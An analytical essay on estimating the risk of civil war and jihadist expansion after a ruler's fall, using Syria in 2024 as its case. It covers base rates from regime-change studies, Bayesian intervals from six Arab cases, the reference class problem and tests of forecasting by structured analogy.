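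The 40 percent figure also depends on how civil war is defined. One of the essay's examples is Hungary in 1919, where a Romanian invasion removed the communist government and its successor killed roughly 5,000 alleged communists and sympathizers. That was a purge as much as a war between two sides, and UCDP would class much of the killing as one-sided violence. Excluding such cases would probably lower the rate.

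Downes proposes two mechanisms. In the first, which he calls military disintegration, an invasion breaks up the defeated army and armed men scatter into the countryside, where some start an insurgency. In Cambodia, for example, Vietnam's army quickly defeated the Khmer Rouge after invading in December 1978, but Pol Pot and many of his fighters escaped to the Thai and Laotian borders and fought the new government for a decade.

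According to Responsible Statecraft's *No way around it, all regime change policies are bound to crash* (2021), Downes argues that the Iraqi army had already disintegrated during the invasion, before the American administrator Paul Bremer dissolved it in May 2003. Many people blame the insurgency on Bremer's order, but Downes argues that it only made matters worse. If he is right, an analyst should not assume that the next invasion will go well as long as nobody repeats that order.

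Downes calls his other mechanism the problem of competing principals. A leader who owes his position to a foreign government has to satisfy both that government and his own people, and the two usually want different things. People at home may rebel if he favors his patron, but the patron may turn on him if he favors them instead. Laurent Kabila came to power in Congo in 1997 with the help of Rwandan troops. He ordered those troops to leave in July 1998, and within days Rwanda was backing a new rebellion against him.

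A new regime's policies can also create enemies. After the CIA helped overthrow President Jacobo Árbenz of Guatemala in 1954, the new leaders reversed his land reform. A later president let the CIA train Cuban exiles in the country, which angered army officers, some of whom rebelled in November 1960. Bunk recounts that the fighting continued in one form or another for more than 30 years and killed about 200,000 people.

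### Which kinds of imposed change are most dangerous

In *Foreign-Imposed Regime Change, State Power and Civil War Onset, 1920–2004*, Peic and Reiter argue that an imposed change leads to civil war when it damages the state's ability to govern its territory, for instance by destroying its army, roads or administration. They tested this with a form of logistic regression designed for rare events, using a list of civil wars based on one by James Fearon and David Laitin, which includes only conflicts with at least 1,000 deaths in total. They concluded that an imposed change almost never caused a civil war unless it both came with a war between states and replaced political institutions as well as the leader.

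Necessary conditions are more useful for ruling out a civil war than for predicting one. If a foreign power removes a ruler without a war, or leaves the country's institutions in place, this result suggests that the intervention adds little risk of civil war. If both conditions are present, civil war is possible but far from certain. The Allies defeated Germany and Japan in 1945 and rewrote their institutions, but neither country had a civil war. Reiter (2011), in *The Poisoned Chalice of Foreign Imposed Regime Change*, recalls that many people hoped to repeat those successes in Afghanistan and Iraq.

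Part of this finding depends on how many years after a regime change are counted. Peic and Reiter count only civil wars that start within five years. The Guatemalan rebellion began more than six years after Árbenz fell, so it falls outside their window but inside the ten-year window that Downes uses. Because Árbenz was overthrown largely through a covert operation, the rebellion could count, in a longer window, as a civil war that followed a change imposed without a war between states.

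The two studies also appear to disagree about institutions. Ray reports that Downes found changes of leader alone particularly likely to turn out badly. Peic and Reiter found that replacing the leader was not enough to make civil war more likely unless institutions changed too. The studies cover different years and use different windows. The coding also matters, because Peic and Reiter found no significant link between institutional change and civil war when they used another dataset's measure of institutional change. An analyst therefore has little reason to change a forecast much based on whether an intervener rewrote the constitution. An analyst has better reason to worry about an invasion that destroys the army or the administration, since both accounts predict trouble in that case.

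The rate of civil war can depend as much on which cases are included as on the choice of window. In one test, Peic and Reiter added years in which foreign powers occupied 15 countries, mostly in Europe during the Second World War. Only Yugoslavia had a new civil war in those years. Counting these occupations as regime changes would make the rate much lower, though German troops were there to suppress any rebellion.

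### Whether interveners choose unstable countries

Foreign powers do not choose their targets at random, so some of those states might have had civil wars anyway. According to Responsible Statecraft, Downes observes that regime change is easiest to achieve in weak states, which are also the states where it is most likely to fail.

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that unstable countries have a 40 percent chance of civil war in any ten years and stable countries a 10 percent chance, and that foreign intervention changes neither. If four-fifths of the countries that interveners choose are unstable, civil war will follow in 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 34 percent of them. If one-fifth of the other countries are unstable, their rate will be 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 10 = 16 percent. Intervention would seem to roughly double the risk even though it had no effect.

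Researchers try to deal with this by controlling for features such as income and ethnic division. *Poisoned Chalice or Just Poison?* (Hashimoto 2017) explains why this is difficult. It reviews research by Downes and Lindsey O'Rourke on conflict between intervening and target states, but the same problem applies to civil war. Controls work only if they capture the factors that both led the intervener to act and affected the outcome. Many good predictors of conflict are consequences of regime change, and controlling for those introduces a new error. If an invasion causes civil war by destroying the army, for example, a model that holds the army's later strength constant will hide part of the invasion's effect. Ray makes a similar criticism of the controls in Downes's book.

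A fairer comparison would be with countries where a foreign power tried to remove the government and failed, because interveners chose those countries too, but failed attempts are hard to list. Hashimoto notes that Downes and O'Rourke listed 25 successful and 32 failed covert attempts between 1816 and 2000, but for overt attempts they listed only the 95 successes.

The objection matters most to a government deciding whether to intervene, because it needs to know what difference its action would make. An analyst forecasting after the ruler has fallen can use the 40 percent figure without knowing how much of the risk the intervention caused, provided that the country resembles the usual targets of intervention. The figure would be a poor guide for an unusually strong or wealthy state.

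### How a risk of one half became one quarter

A widely quoted base rate can be far too high. In 2002 the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler wrote that countries emerging from civil war face an average 50 percent risk of renewed conflict within five years. Supporters of a stronger UN role in peacebuilding seized on the figure, and the UN used it in preparing its Peacebuilding Commission.

Suhrke and Samset (2007), in *What's in a Figure?*, reexamined the data, which covered 1960 to 1999, by counting countries. Of the 49 that had been through a civil war, 13 (about 26 percent) had another within five years. Another 12 had a second war later, as Algeria did in 1991 after gaining independence in 1962. About half had no second war in the period. Collier and his colleagues had also lowered their estimate. In 2006 they put the risk at 20.6 percent over the first four years, then at 23 percent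 in a revision of the same paper two months later. These figures attracted far less attention than the original estimate.

The new estimates are closer to the recount than they seem, because they cover four years rather than five. If the risk is the same every year, a rate r over m years can be converted to a rate over n years with the formula

rate over n years = 1 − (1 − r)^(n/m).

On this assumption, a risk of 20.6 percent over four years becomes 25 percent over five, and 23 percent becomes 28. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since the danger tends to be greatest soon after a war ends, but all three results are consistent with a risk of about one in four.

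Relying on the original 50 percent figure would have made forecasts worse. If a quarter of these countries relapse within five years, an analyst who always says 50 percent will have an average Brier score of 0.25, while one who always says 25 percent will score about 0.19 (lower is better). Finding the error required counting the cases, because the figure came from well-known economists and a published article, and checking the source's reputation would not have caught it.

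### Comparing the frequencies

The table collects the counts. The last two rows are not rates of civil war, though people could easily quote them that way.

| Source | Cases | Outcome and observation window | Frequency | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chenoweth and Stephan | Violent campaigns, 1900–2006 | Civil war within ten years | 43% | 28% after nonviolent campaigns |
| Bunk | Foreign-imposed regime changes | Civil war within ten years | More than 40% | Roughly 10% for all countries, from the calculation above |
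| Peic and Reiter | Foreign-imposed regime changes, 1920–2004 | Start of a civil war within five years | No overall rate; war between states and institutional change virtually necessary | Countries without an imposed change |
| Suhrke and Samset | 49 countries that had a civil war, 1960–99 | Another civil war within five years | 13 of 49 | 12 more relapsed later |
| Clarke | 123 successful revolutions, 1900–2015 | Old regime restored by irregular means | 22 of 123 | Attempts succeeded about 50% of the time after nonviolent revolutions and 10% after very violent ones |
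| Hausken and Ncube | 87 revolutions, 1961–2011 | Incumbent lost power in the upheaval | 53 of 87 | 21 incumbents kept power |

Some rates look further apart than they are because they cover different periods. Converting from ten years to five with the same formula lowers the rate after violent campaigns from 43 percent to about 25, the rate after nonviolent campaigns from 28 percent to about 15, and the rate after an imposed change from 40 percent to about 23. The five-year rate after violent campaigns is almost exactly the relapse rate Suhrke and Samset found, which makes sense because most of those campaigns were already wars.

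A reasonable starting estimate for the chance of civil war within five years is therefore about 25 percent for a country whose ruler has just lost a civil war, and about 15 percent for one whose ruler was ousted by peaceful protests. Both estimates are uncertain because they are based on a few dozen cases. The second is less certain because it rests on a single dataset, which its authors recently corrected.

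### Jihadist expansion

None of these counts gives a usable base rate for jihadist expansion after a ruler's fall. The Political Instability Task Force's *Consolidated Problem Set, Historical State Armed Conflicts and Regime Crises, 1955-2018* (2018) includes several Islamist insurgencies, but it lists only wars and crises. It leaves out countries where a ruler fell and neither followed, so it can't be used to calculate how often jihadists gain ground.

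The cases on the list also began in different ways. In Afghanistan, a Soviet-backed government fell in 1992, the victorious factions fought one another, and the Taliban took Kabul in 1996. In Algeria, the war began after the government cancelled an election that an Islamist party had won. The ruling establishment never lost power, so Algeria would not belong in a class of cases in which rulers fell.

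The threshold makes an even greater difference. Four Arab rulers fell in 2011 and early 2012, in Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen. Within five years jihadists had carried out attacks in all four countries and held a city for months in two of them (Sirte in Libya and Mukalla in Yemen), but they had not taken national power in any. The rate is 100 percent, 50 percent or zero, depending on whether expansion means carrying out attacks, holding a city or taking national power. The four cases also belong to a single regional wave. After Suharto fell in Indonesia in 1998, jihadists carried out deadly bombings, including the one in Bali in 2002, but did not seize a city.

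Research on what happens once such a war has started is more helpful. The peace researchers Desirée Nilsson and Isak Svensson have found that conflicts involving Islamist rebels are more likely than others to start again after they stop. Jihadists have also tended to take territory where a civil war was already going on, as in Afghanistan in the 1990s, northern Mali in 2012, and Libya and Yemen in 2015. This suggests estimating the risk in two steps:

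chance of expansion = (chance of war × chance of expansion if there is war) + (chance of no war × chance of expansion without war).

An analyst could use 25 percent for the chance of civil war within five years. If jihadists seized a city in half of such wars and in 4 percent of the countries that stayed at peace, the overall chance of a seizure would be 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.04, or about 16 percent. If they seized one in only a fifth of the wars, it would be 8 percent. These rates of seizure are invented, and there is no good count to replace them. An analyst has to estimate them from conditions in the particular country, such as whether jihadists already have fighters and weapons there.

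## How much can a handful of past cases tell us?

Broad reference classes mix countries that have little in common. Chenoweth and Stephan's 323 campaigns, for example, stretch over a century and most of the world, so a forecaster thinking about Syria might prefer a few cases closer in place and time. Cole (2024), in *Syrians finally Won the Arab Spring*, called Assad the seventh long-ruling Arab dictator to fall since January 2011. Before him came Zine El Abidine Ben Ali of Tunisia, Hosni Mubarak of Egypt, Muammar Gaddafi of Libya, Ali Abdullah Saleh of Yemen and Omar al-Bashir of Sudan. Cole does not name Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria, but the count reaches seven only if he is included.

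Three of those six countries had a major new war within five years. The resulting base rate of 50 percent is a very uncertain estimate of the risk for the seventh.

### Three wars in six countries, or none

"Major new war" here means fighting on a national scale over who governs, which is a looser definition than UCDP's threshold of 1,000 battle deaths in a year.

| Country | Ruler's fall | Major new war within five years | Time since the fall |
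|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | January 2011 | None | |
| Egypt | February 2011 | None, though an insurgency grew in Sinai | |
| Libya | August to October 2011 | Rival governments, from summer 2014 | About three years |
| Yemen | November 2011 to February 2012 | Ansarallah and its opponents, from 2014–15 | Between two years seven months and three years four months |
| Algeria | April 2019 | None | |
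| Sudan | 11 April 2019 | Army and Rapid Support Forces, from 15 April 2023 | Four years and four days |

The count is zero out of six with a two-year observation window and three out of six with a five-year window. In the spring of 2014, an analyst reviewing the four rulers of 2011 would have found no major new war in their countries two years on and might have concluded that civil war was an unlikely aftermath, but two of those countries were at war within a year.

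With so few cases, a few days can change the result. A four-year window misses Sudan's war by four days. In Libya, whether the war falls inside a three-year window depends on when the window starts. UCDP's *Libya* treats the rebels as the government from 26 August 2011, when they claimed victory in Tripoli. It dates the start of the clashes that reactivated the conflict to 7 September 2014, which is twelve days too late if the window starts on 26 August 2011. If the window starts at Gaddafi's death in October 2011, the war falls inside it. The war also falls inside if the forecaster counts the militia battle for Tripoli in July 2014, which UCDP classes as a non-state conflict.

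In Yemen, neither the transfer of power nor the war that followed has a clear date. According to UCDP's *Yemen (North Yemen): Government*, Saleh signed an agreement to give up power in November 2011, and his deputy took over the following February. Ansarallah, the movement often called the Houthis, captured most of the capital in September 2014 and ousted the government in January 2015, and a Saudi-led coalition began bombing it in March. Depending on these choices, a three-year count for the six countries could be zero, one or two.

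Lowering the threshold to 25 battle deaths a year adds Egypt, where jihadists in the Sinai Peninsula fought the security forces throughout 2014. UCDP's *Egypt* records this as the restart of a conflict that had been inactive since the 1990s. The violence was already serious in 2013, after the army removed Mubarak's elected successor, but UCDP left that year out because the main group, Ansar Bayt al-Maqdis, had not yet stated a political goal. Coders dated the goal to 1 February 2014, based on an article about the group's views. The insurgency continued under the name of the Islamic State until 2022.

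Tunisia is narrowly excluded. In March 2016, five years and about two months after Ben Ali's fall, an Islamic State affiliate attacked the border town of Ben Guerdane. The US State Department's *Country Reports on Terrorism 2016* (2017) reports 67 deaths, including those of 49 attackers.

In Algeria, by contrast, the government's long conflict with al-Qaeda's North African branch had been fading for a decade and, according to UCDP's *Algeria*, became inactive in 2019, the year Bouteflika lost power.

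### When a war counts as new

Yemen raises a harder problem than dates because the country was already at war when Saleh fell. UCDP treats the conflict over its government as continuous since 2008, and fighting with al-Qaeda's Yemeni branch alone killed about 1,200 people in 2011, up from 200 the year before. Strictly speaking, the far larger war of 2015 was a continuation of that conflict.

*UCDP Onset Dataset Codebook* (Öberg, Dale and Yilmaz, 2024) offers three ways to code the start of a conflict within a country. One compares each conflict only with its own history. Under that rule, the fight for Sanaa is still a continuation, but Yemen has an onset in 2015 because a separate conflict with the Islamic State became active that year (UCDP, *Yemen (North Yemen): Islamic State*). A second looks at the whole country and treats a state with an ongoing conflict as not at risk of a new one,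 which removes Yemen from the class. The third allows new conflicts to begin during old ones, but measures the quiet period before a restart across the whole country.

Forecasters also have to choose how long that quiet period must be. Öberg and colleagues provide versions for 1, 2, 3, 5, 10 and 20 years. In the country-level version with five quiet years, Libya drops out because its conflict had been active in 2011. Sudan drops out too, because UCDP's *Government of Sudan* lists the conflict over government as active from 1983 until 2018. Sudan's new war, in which UCDP counted more than 12,000 deaths in 2025 alone, therefore does not count as an onset. That leaves one onset, Egypt's, in five countries.

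Each of these counts is defensible. A researcher studying why wars begin has good reason to exclude countries already fighting, while an aid agency planning for refugees needs to count the fighting whether or not UCDP assigns it a new number. The problem is choosing a definition after seeing which one gives the more striking figure. With six well-known cases, it is hard to choose without already knowing which one that is.

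### What three out of six implies

Suppose the question is whether a major new war begins within five years. Many underlying rates could have produced three wars in six countries. If the true rate were 50 percent, we would see exactly three wars 31 percent of the time. If it were 20 percent, we would still see exactly three 8 percent of the time. So the record favours a rate of 50 percent over 20 percent by less than four to one, which is weak evidence.

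To turn this into an interval, the forecaster needs a prior, which is an assumption about how plausible each rate was before anyone looked at the cases. The simplest is a uniform prior, under which every rate from zero to 100 percent is equally plausible. The forecaster then weights each rate p by the chance that it would produce the record, which is proportional to p³(1 − p)³. The result is a beta distribution with a mean of 0.50 and 95 percent of its probability between about 0.18 and 0.82.

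For k wars in n cases, the mean under a uniform prior is

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 2),

as though the forecaster had seen one extra war and one extra peaceful case. This matters most when the count is zero. No wars in six cases gives an estimate of 1/8, or about 13 percent, where the raw share would imply that war was impossible.

| What the forecaster counts | Count | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
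| Major new war within two years | 0 of 6 | 0.13 | 0.00 to 0.41 |
| Major new war within five years | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.82 |
| The same, plus Egypt's smaller insurgency | 4 of 6 | 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.90 |
| Onset within five years, after five quiet years, without Yemen | 1 of 5 | 0.29 | 0.04 to 0.64 |

Additional cases narrow the estimate slowly. In April 2019, when Bouteflika fell in Algeria and Bashir in Sudan, a forecaster had four earlier cases, two of which had led to war. Those cases give a mean estimate of 50 percent for the probability of war, with an interval from 15 to 85 percent. Learning how Algeria and Sudan turned out took five more years and narrowed the interval by three percentage points at each end. Narrowing it to ten points either side of 50 percent would take nearly a hundred independent cases.

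The forecast for a single country is the mean, which is 50 percent for both three wars in six cases and thirty in sixty, even though the interval is wider for the smaller class. The wider the interval, the more the forecaster should revise the estimate after a new case. One more war would raise it from 50 to 56 percent in the small class, and from 50 to 51 percent in the large one.

### Falls in one wave are not independent

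Those intervals assume that the outcomes are independent, so that each country counts as a full case. But four of the six rulers fell within about a year of one another, in nearby countries, and their successors had some of the same enemies and patrons. UCDP's *Egypt* reports that on a single day in November 2014 the leader of the Islamic State accepted pledges of allegiance from groups in Egypt, Libya, Yemen and Saudi Arabia. UCDP's *Tunisia* describes the Islamic State's conflict with the Tunisian government as closely linked to Libya. Cole writes that the United Arab Emirates has backed armed factions in Libya, Yemen and Sudan.

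Some evidence suggests that the Arab Spring uprisings had separate causes. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program attributes the Libyan protests to domestic politics and Gaddafi's repression, and denies that events in Tunisia and Egypt inspired them. But even if the uprisings had separate causes, the wars that followed could still have had causes in common.

A standard formula converts correlated cases into an equivalent number of independent ones:

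effective number of cases = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two cases. It comes from the variance of an average. With independent outcomes, the variance of the share that had a war is p(1 − p)/n. If every pair is correlated, the pairs add to the variance, which becomes p(1 − p)/n multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Dividing n by that factor gives the number of independent cases that would leave the forecaster equally uncertain.

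If the correlation ρ is 0.2, six cases carry as much information as three independent ones. Treating the record as one and a half wars in three cases, a rough but usable approximation, leaves the mean at 0.50 and widens the interval to between 0.12 and 0.88. If ρ is 0.5, the six cases are equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. Adding countries from the same wave doesn't solve this problem, because the effective number of cases can never exceed 1/ρ. With ρ at 0.2, even a hundred such countries would be equivalent to fewer than five independent cases.

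Perhaps only falls in the same wave are correlated. Four of the six cases fell around 2011 and two in 2019, so fewer pairs would be correlated, and at ρ = 0.2 the six cases would be worth about four independent ones. Six outcomes are far too few to estimate ρ, so the forecaster has to guess it.

Correlation between past cases is less of a drawback when the case being forecast belongs to the same wave. If a fifth Arab ruler had fallen in 2012, the outcomes in the other four countries would have helped forecasters because his country shared conditions with them. Assad fell more than a decade later, after the Islamic State had lost its territory in Syria and Iraq, so conditions peculiar to 2011 are less useful for forecasting what follows in Syria.

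### Weighting cases by similarity

So far every case has counted equally, but Syria in 2024 resembled some of these countries more than others. Cole thought Syria differed from Egypt because the Syrian officer corps had collapsed, and feared it might follow Yemen or Libya. A forecaster can express such views as weights, from 0 for an irrelevant case to 1 for one that counts fully. The estimate is then the total weight of the countries that had a war divided by the total weight of all the countries.

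The weights below are invented. The first set belongs to someone who thinks the most important factor is whether several armed forces existed outside a single army when the ruler fell. The second belongs to someone who thinks a long earlier war leaves people too exhausted to start another.

| Country | Major new war within five years | Weight by rival armed forces | Weight by earlier war |
|---|---|---|---|
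| Libya | Yes | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Yemen | Yes | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Sudan | Yes | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Egypt | No | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Tunisia | No | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Algeria | No | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Weighted share with war | | 2.4 ÷ 3.0 = 0.80 | 1.6 ÷ 3.0 = 0.53 |

The same six outcomes give 80 percent or 53 percent depending on the theory of similarity, and we can't tell from the six cases which theory is right. Giving Libya a weight of 1 and every other case a weight of 0 would reproduce the simple analogy with Libya.

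Choosing weights is especially risky here because the analyst already knows how each case ended. An analyst who expects war in Syria will easily notice what Syria shares with Yemen. One safeguard is to write down the relevant features first, using only what observers knew on the day each ruler fell, and then look up the outcomes. This works better for obscure cases than for famous ones.

### Pulling the estimate toward a broader base rate

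The uniform prior implies that, before looking at the Arab cases, a forecaster should have expected war half the time after a ruler fell. The larger reference classes suggest something like 15 to 25 percent within five years, so it makes more sense to start from a broad base rate and adjust it using the six Arab cases. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because the estimate from the small sample is pulled toward the rate in the larger one.

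In practice, the forecaster treats the base rate as a number of imaginary earlier cases. Take an illustrative rate of 15 percent and count it as ten cases, which amounts to 1.5 wars in ten. Adding the real record gives

(3 + 1.5) ÷ (6 + 10) = 0.28.

This is a weighted average, with 6/16 of the weight on the Arab record of 50 percent and 10/16 on the base rate. The 95 percent interval is still wide, from about 10 to 52 percent, but its upper end is far below the 82 percent from the six cases alone.

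Counting the 15 percent base rate as ten cases amounts to believing that the true risk of war varies across classes of fallen rulers with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The more a forecaster thinks Arab republics resemble other dictatorships, the larger the number of cases should be. Counting the base rate as four cases gives an estimated risk of 0.36, and counting it as twenty gives 0.23.

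The other inputs matter about as much. Starting from 25 percent, the rough five-year figure for countries emerging from a civil war, gives a forecast of 0.34. Keeping the 15 percent but treating the six correlated cases as three gives (1.5 + 1.5) ÷ 13, or 0.23. Shrinkage also greatly narrows the disagreement about similarity. When each set of weights goes into the same formula, the forecaster who stressed rival armed forces gets 0.30 and the one who stressed earlier wars gets 0.24, which reduces the gap between them from 27 points to six.

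Forecasters should not count the same wars twice. Chenoweth and Stephan's dataset of campaigns ends in 2006, so a base rate drawn from it includes none of the six Arab cases. A dataset that ran to the present would include all six, and the forecaster would have to remove them before calculating the base rate.

Only the dates and outcomes in this calculation come straight from the historical record, and even they do so only up to a point. The forecaster has to judge which rulers belong in the class, what counts as a war, how long to watch for one, how strongly the cases depend on one another, which similarities matter, which base rate to start from and how many cases that base rate is worth. The formula doesn't remove these judgments, but it lets a critic see each one, change it and find out how much the answer changes.

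### The reference class problem

Even choosing a base rate requires knowing which class of cases Syria belongs to, and it belongs to many. Among the six cases, war followed in two of the three countries where the government had been fighting an internal conflict the year before the ruler fell (Yemen and Sudan, but not Algeria). It followed in one of the three where generals pushed the ruler out (Sudan, but not Egypt or Algeria), and in the only one where armed rebels took the capital. Moving the starting date back to 2003 would add the fall of Saddam Hussein and make the overall count four in seven.

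Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The probability of an event seems to depend on how one classifies it, and no classification is obviously correct. This is usually seen as a problem for accounts that define probability as a frequency. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it also affects the main rival accounts, including those that treat probability as a degree of belief, at least in any version substantial enough to guide decisions.

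Hájek separates a metaphysical problem from a practical one. The metaphysical problem is what the probability of war in Syria really is. He answers that probability is always conditional. There is one probability of war given that a long-ruling Arab leader has fallen and another given that rebels have taken the capital, and no further fact determines which of them is the probability for Syria. The practical problem is which of these probabilities a forecaster should act on, and Hájek concedes that his answer doesn't solve it.

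Using the narrowest class that fits leaves out the fewest relevant facts, but it also leaves few cases to learn from. Between 2011 and 2019, Libya was the only Arab country where rebels drove a long-ruling leader from the capital. One war in one case gives, under a uniform prior, an interval from 0.16 to 0.99 for the probability of war. If the class is limited further to countries that had already been through more than a decade of civil war, no cases remain. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, observe that many of the risks that matter are unique in this sense, though they also cite the opposite view, that every event is unique in some way and everything depends on how one draws the class.

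One way forecasters deal with this problem is to use more than one reference class. The Good Judgment Project, a team that won a series of American government forecasting tournaments, trained its volunteers to consider several reference classes before the details of a question, and to average when they had several estimates of the same event. Averaging protects against one badly chosen class, but it protects less than it seems to when the classes overlap. For example, a class of Arab rulers and a class of rulers who fell in 2011 contain many of the same wars.

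Another approach is to estimate statistically how much each feature matters, but this needs far more than six cases. For example, the three countries that went to war all had powerful armed forces outside a single chain of command when the ruler fell or soon after: the revolutionary brigades in Libya, a split army and Ansarallah in Yemen, and the Rapid Support Forces in Sudan. No force in Tunisia, Egypt or Algeria could challenge the army for the capital. This feature separates the six countries perfectly, but there are only 20 ways to pick three countries out of six, so an irrelevant feature present in three of them would have a one-in-twenty chance of matching exactly the three that had wars. Anyone who looked through twenty such features could expect to find one that matched by chance. The reasons to take rival armies seriously come mostly from other evidence, such as Downes's work on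 what happens when invasions break up armies.

Larger datasets reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for someone making many predictions at once, because errors across those predictions reveal which groupings work badly, but that the tools can't solve it for a single prediction. A model could therefore be well calibrated over hundreds of countries, and we still might not know whether its probability for Syria was the right one.

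The remaining option is to report a range along with the central estimate. The range should reflect differences between defensible reference classes, weights and priors, but not between definitions of war, because changing the definition changes the question. For a major new war within five years, the calculations that shrink toward a broad base rate give 23 to 36 percent. A forecaster might report about 30 percent with that range, and add that much of the spread comes from the choice of base rate and the weight given to it.

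Forecasters can still usefully give a number despite such a range. Mellers and colleagues report that rounding the probabilities given by the tournaments' best forecasters to the nearest tenth made their forecasts measurably less accurate. Those forecasters were unusually skilled, revised often, and answered many kinds of geopolitical questions, so their results don't justify the same precision in a forecast based on six Arab rulers. But an estimate of 30 percent still gives a minister information that "a real risk of civil war" does not.

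## How accurate are forecasts from analogy when they are tested?

A forecast of about 30 percent for a new war in Syria is useful only if the method behind it is more accurate than an experienced diplomat's opinion. The experiments by Ghilani and colleagues can't settle this, because they tested whether an analogy changes people's predictions, not whether it improves them. Other researchers have compared forecasts with what happened, and their results suggest that experts forecast better when they list and rate several source cases than when they simply give an opinion. However, the main test of that procedure covered only eight conflicts, most of them about pay or business. The evidence for starting from base rates comes from far more forecasts, but usually on questions that closed within months.

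### How structured analogies work

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, proposed a procedure that makes experts search their memories for analogies before they forecast. They thought this was necessary because, as they explained in a fuller working paper of the same title (2004), they suspected that people look for an analogy that supports their forecast and then stop. When American officials approved an oil refinery at Eastport in Maine, for example, they relied on a comparison with Milford Haven in Wales, which had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In 1996 a supertanker ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

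The procedure has five steps:

1. An administrator writes a short, accurate description of the target case, with advice from neutral experts or from experts with opposing biases, and lists the possible outcomes.
2. The administrator recruits experts who are likely to know of similar cases, preferably at least five of them.
3. Each expert describes as many source cases as they can, without yet considering how similar they are.
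4. Each expert lists similarities and differences, rates every source case from 0 to 10 for similarity, and matches its outcome to one of the possible outcomes of the target case.
5. The administrator derives a forecast by a rule chosen in advance. Green and Armstrong took the outcome of the source case that the expert rated most similar.

Suppose an expert on Syria rates Libya 8 for similarity, and Egypt and Tunisia 7 each. Under that rule the forecast is war, because Libya had one. Egypt and Tunisia don't affect the forecast, although the expert thought them nearly as similar and neither had a major new war. The experts search widely, but each forecast depends on a single source case.

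The administrator makes the forecast because experts don't always follow their own evidence. Green and Armstrong asked the experts for predictions too, and in 22 cases these contradicted the analogies the experts had just described. The experts were right in 25 percent of those cases, while the administrator's rule would have been right in 45 percent.

People can also fail to use what they know about how similar cases ended. The working paper retells a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who worked with a small team on a new curriculum for Israeli schools. The team members expected the work to take between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked a colleague with long experience of such projects how comparable teams had done. The colleague recalled that about 40 percent had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The project took eight years. The colleague's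 answer was closer to a base rate than to an analogy, since it summed up a whole class of projects.

### Eight disguised conflicts

Green and Armstrong sent experts descriptions of real conflicts, each at most two pages long, and disguised the conflicts that had already ended. They discarded the answers in eight cases where an expert recognized the conflict. For each conflict, the experts chose among three to six possible outcomes. Sixty-six experts without a set method made 106 forecasts, and experts who used structured analogies made another 97. The table shows the share of correct forecasts, with the number of forecasts in brackets.

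| Conflict | Guessing at random | Unaided experts | Structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile bid for a telecommunications company | 25% | 0% (8) | 8% (12) |
| Artists occupying a gallery to demand state support | 17% | 10% (20) | 27% (11) |
| Professional sports players threatening to strike over pay | 25% | 18% (11) | 57% (14) |
| Employee contesting the downgrading of her job | 25% | 31% (13) | 36% (14) |
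| Manufacturer under political pressure to invest in new plants | 33% | 36% (14) | 38% (8) |
| Appliance maker's proposal to a supermarket chain | 33% | 38% (17) | 50% (12) |
| Two neighbouring countries in a dispute over a dam | 33% | 50% (8) | 92% (12) |
| Nurses threatening to strike over pay | 33% | 73% (15) | 57% (14) |
| Average | 28% | 32% (106) | 46% (97) |

The average weights every conflict equally, however many experts answered. Structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts, but most of the gain came from the sports players' dispute (39 points) and the dam dispute (42 points). The average gain across the other six was under five points.

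With so few conflicts, luck could produce a gain of this size. Green and Armstrong calculated how often the average gain would be at least as large if each of the eight differences were equally likely to favour either method. This happens in 11 of the 256 possible combinations, giving a p-value of 0.04. That figure counts only results that favour structured analogies. Researchers usually also count equally large results in the other direction, which doubles the p-value to about 0.09.

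The dam dispute is the closest of the eight conflicts to violence after a revolution. Both countries had moved troops to the border, and the downstream country was threatening to bomb the dam. Eleven of the 12 structured forecasts were right, compared with four of the eight unaided ones. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one crisis between two governments, and the experts had to choose among three outcomes. None of the eight conflicts was a civil war or followed the fall of a ruler.

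Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the two methods at random. They considered random assignment unnecessary because they wanted expertise rather than a representative sample. But listing and rating analogies took more work, and fewer people agreed to do it, so those who did may already have been more careful forecasters.

Some experts who were asked for analogies couldn't think of any. Green and Armstrong counted these experts' 44 forecasts as unaided, which didn't lower the unaided group's accuracy, because they were slightly more accurate than the group's other forecasts. But counting them this way makes the procedure look more widely usable than it was, since almost a third of the attempts to use it produced no analogy. A ministry that accepted the experts' unaided forecasts in those cases would have been right about 42 percent of the time overall, compared with 46 percent for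 the forecasts made with analogies.

### The 60 percent figure

Experts were right 60 percent of the time when they could think of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Only 23 forecasts met both conditions, fewer than three for each conflict. If the forecasts were independent and about 14 were right, a uniform prior gives a 95 percent interval for accuracy of 41 to 78 percent, which includes the method's overall accuracy of 46 percent.

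The result is still plausible. Experts with two or more analogies were right 56 percent of the time, and those with only one were right 38 percent of the time. When the analogies came from the experts' own lives or those of people close to them, they were right 49 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent when they knew the analogies second hand. Firsthand experience seems to have helped in this test, although Jervis treated it as something that distorts judgment. An expert who has been through a pay dispute knows details that a newspaper leaves out. But few people have been through two revolutions, so a government might struggle to find experts on Syria who meet both conditions.

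It is also unclear whether the additional analogies improved the forecasts. When Green and Armstrong pooled all 210 analogies and combined them in four different ways, accuracy was 39 or 40 percent, lower than when they used only each expert's closest analogy. Experts who listed several analogies may have forecast better because they knew more or tried harder. Long experience does not explain the difference, because specialists with at least five years in conflict management did slightly worse than those with less.

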